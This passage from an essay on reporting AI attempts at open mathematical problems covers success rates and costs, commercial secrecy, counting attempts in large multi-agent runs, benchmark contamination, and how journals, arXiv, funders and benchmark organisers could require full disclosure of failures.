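| Within three attempts, counting only new solutions? | 9 / 200 | 4.5% |
| Within three attempts, without the reworded problems? | 10 / 186 | 5.4% |
| How often is a claimed solution a full one? | about 24 / 180 | 13% |
| How often is one that passed both filters? | 20 / 36 | 56% |
| What does a new solution cost? | $83,600 / 9 | about $9,300 |

The second row uses the sample of rejected outputs. One of the 36 sampled was a full solution, which suggests about four among all 144, with a range of 1 to 18. The third row uses the pass@k estimator, which counts a problem solved in one of three attempts as two-thirds of a success.

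Because the company drew its 200 problems at random from the 800, its results can also be used to estimate how the system would do on the 600 it didn't try. With three attempts at each problem, the system should solve about 48 of the 800, with a 95% range of roughly 25 to 80. The same figures would not support this estimate if staff had picked the 200 most promising problems.

The $9,300 is nearly 250 times the announced $38. Having referees read the discards accounts for $10,800 of the total, or 13%. A company unwilling to pay for that could skip it and say so, and readers would then treat the 3.3% as a minimum.

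### Commercial secrecy

Companies may not want competitors to know what an unreleased model can't do, how much they spend, or which problems they consider promising. Lee names competitive risk and intellectual property among the obstacles to publishing failures, and doesn't claim to have a solution.

A company reveals much less by publishing totals than by publishing logs. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that it had tried about 4,000 problems but did not explain how its model worked. A company can also delay the list of failures until it has released the model, or let an outside auditor inspect the logs and publish only the counts. If it withholds something, it can record the omission in a drops manifest, so that readers at least know that the information exists and why it is missing.

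A company running its own model on its own computers can still make attempts that nobody else knows about. An auditor can count only the logs the company provides. Epoch AI avoided this problem by running FrontierMath Erdős itself, but outsiders can do this only with models they can access.

### What counts as an attempt when 10,000 agents work together

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run shows why attempts can be difficult to count. According to Jiang and colleagues, the agents exchanged roughly 2.7 million messages, and writing and checking the Lean proof took 17 hours more after the main run. Some agents presumably pursued ideas that failed, but if each of these counted as a failed attempt, the number of failures would depend on how finely the software divided the work.

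The best solution is to count everything the system does on one problem, from the first prompt to the final answer, as one attempt, with a budget that covers all the agents. The Navier–Stokes run would then count as one success. If OpenAI had launched the same agents on the problem twice before without success, its record would be one success in three attempts.

This doesn't work as well when agents share what they learn across problems. Suppose a system working on 500 problems proves a lemma for one and uses it to solve six others. Those six successes aren't independent, and the system might have solved none of them if it had started with a different problem. The team can still report the share solved and the total cost, but nobody can use the usual formulas to predict how well the system would do on a single problem. Running the whole campaign several times would show how much the results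 vary, but few teams could afford it.

### The burden on individuals

For most purposes, a student who casually tries problems with a chatbot can report enough in one sentence, such as "I tried this model on eight problems, about three times each, and this is the only one it solved." The student doesn't need to hire referees or publish a hash. For its informal experiment last summer, First Proof asked the public only for a complete transcript and a record of the resources used, and chat programs already save transcripts.

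Software can do more of the reporting. Jiang and colleagues describe TheoremDB, a shared database whose program can record each step an AI system tries in a Lean proof, its outcome and its computing cost. Other systems can check these records before repeating a search, so logging a failure may save someone else money.

Lee worries that a large number of trivial failure reports could be worse than leaving failures unreported, as happens now. That is a good reason not to write papers about trivial failures, but a database of attempts, like the one Ivanisvili and Seven started in January, needs only a line for each failure.

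People who tried once, got nothing and lost interest may still not report the attempt. A survey could reach some of them by asking a random sample of mathematicians how many problems they gave to an AI system last month and how many it solved, though their answers would depend on memory.

### Spoiled problems

Publishing everything can contaminate a test for later models, although a list of failures alone reveals no solutions. Publishing a correct proof does make a problem unreliable as a test, but mathematicians want to see the proof, and nobody would hide a proof of an important theorem to protect a benchmark.

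Logs of failed attempts are harder to report because they can contain part of a good idea. A later model trained on them may finish the proof, making it unclear which system deserves the credit. A team can publish the counts immediately and the logs after a fixed delay, or keep some of the problems private for later tests. First Proof instead uses ten new problems each time, which works as long as mathematicians keep supplying unpublished results. Famous open problems can't be replaced this way, since each can be solved for the first time only once.

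### Who could require more

Companies already disclose some of this information. OpenAI's October release included totals, computing estimates and Lean files, but did not list the failed problems or the number of attempts at each. AGMAI, whose members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, can make recommendations but has no decision-making power at any AI company. OpenAI says it will keep updating its standards in response to feedback.

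Journals and conferences can refuse papers that lack the required information, but a requirement has little effect if nobody enforces it. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, describes serving on the programme committee of SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference. At least 12 of his 42 assigned papers were low-quality and relied heavily on AI. The conference required authors to disclose their use of AI, but he found the rule too vague. Authors who broke it were rarely disciplined, and few who followed it gave enough detail to be useful.

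One group told the SODA referees that it had never read its own submission, which was an experiment to see whether AI-written work could get past human reviewers. If the referees had accepted it, the group might have announced a success, and readers would not have known how many other papers it had submitted. Kretschmer wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure. A conference could deal with this case by asking how many papers from the same system were submitted to it.

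Authors don't always follow mandatory reporting rules. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite a 2006 study of an economics journal that required authors to deposit their data. Only 68 of 266 papers had the required entry, and researchers could replicate the results of just 14 of 62. An editor or a program therefore has to check that the required information is there before a paper appears. Tao suggests that journals could automatically flag submissions with inadequate verification or missing attribution, and the same software could flag a missing count of attempts.

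The preprint site arXiv could reach more authors than any single journal, because mathematicians post papers there before refereeing. On its submission form, it could ask authors who used AI to prove something how many problems they tried, how many attempts they made and how many problems they solved. Nobody could check most of the answers, but authors would have to lie to hide their failures, whereas now they can just leave them out.

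Funders can require grant recipients to publish the full record. The Leiden working group recommends that funders consider the group's values when they evaluate collaborations with industry. Researchers also need somewhere to publish complete records. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), written after 32 mathematicians met in October, recommends curated repositories and publication formats that can accommodate databases.

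Benchmark organisers have the most direct control over reporting, because they can make publication of every output a condition of entry, as First Proof does. A company can instead publish on its own website, where neither the organisers nor journals, arXiv or funders can set reporting requirements. Journalists and mathematicians can then ask the company how many problems it tried, and report when it doesn't answer.
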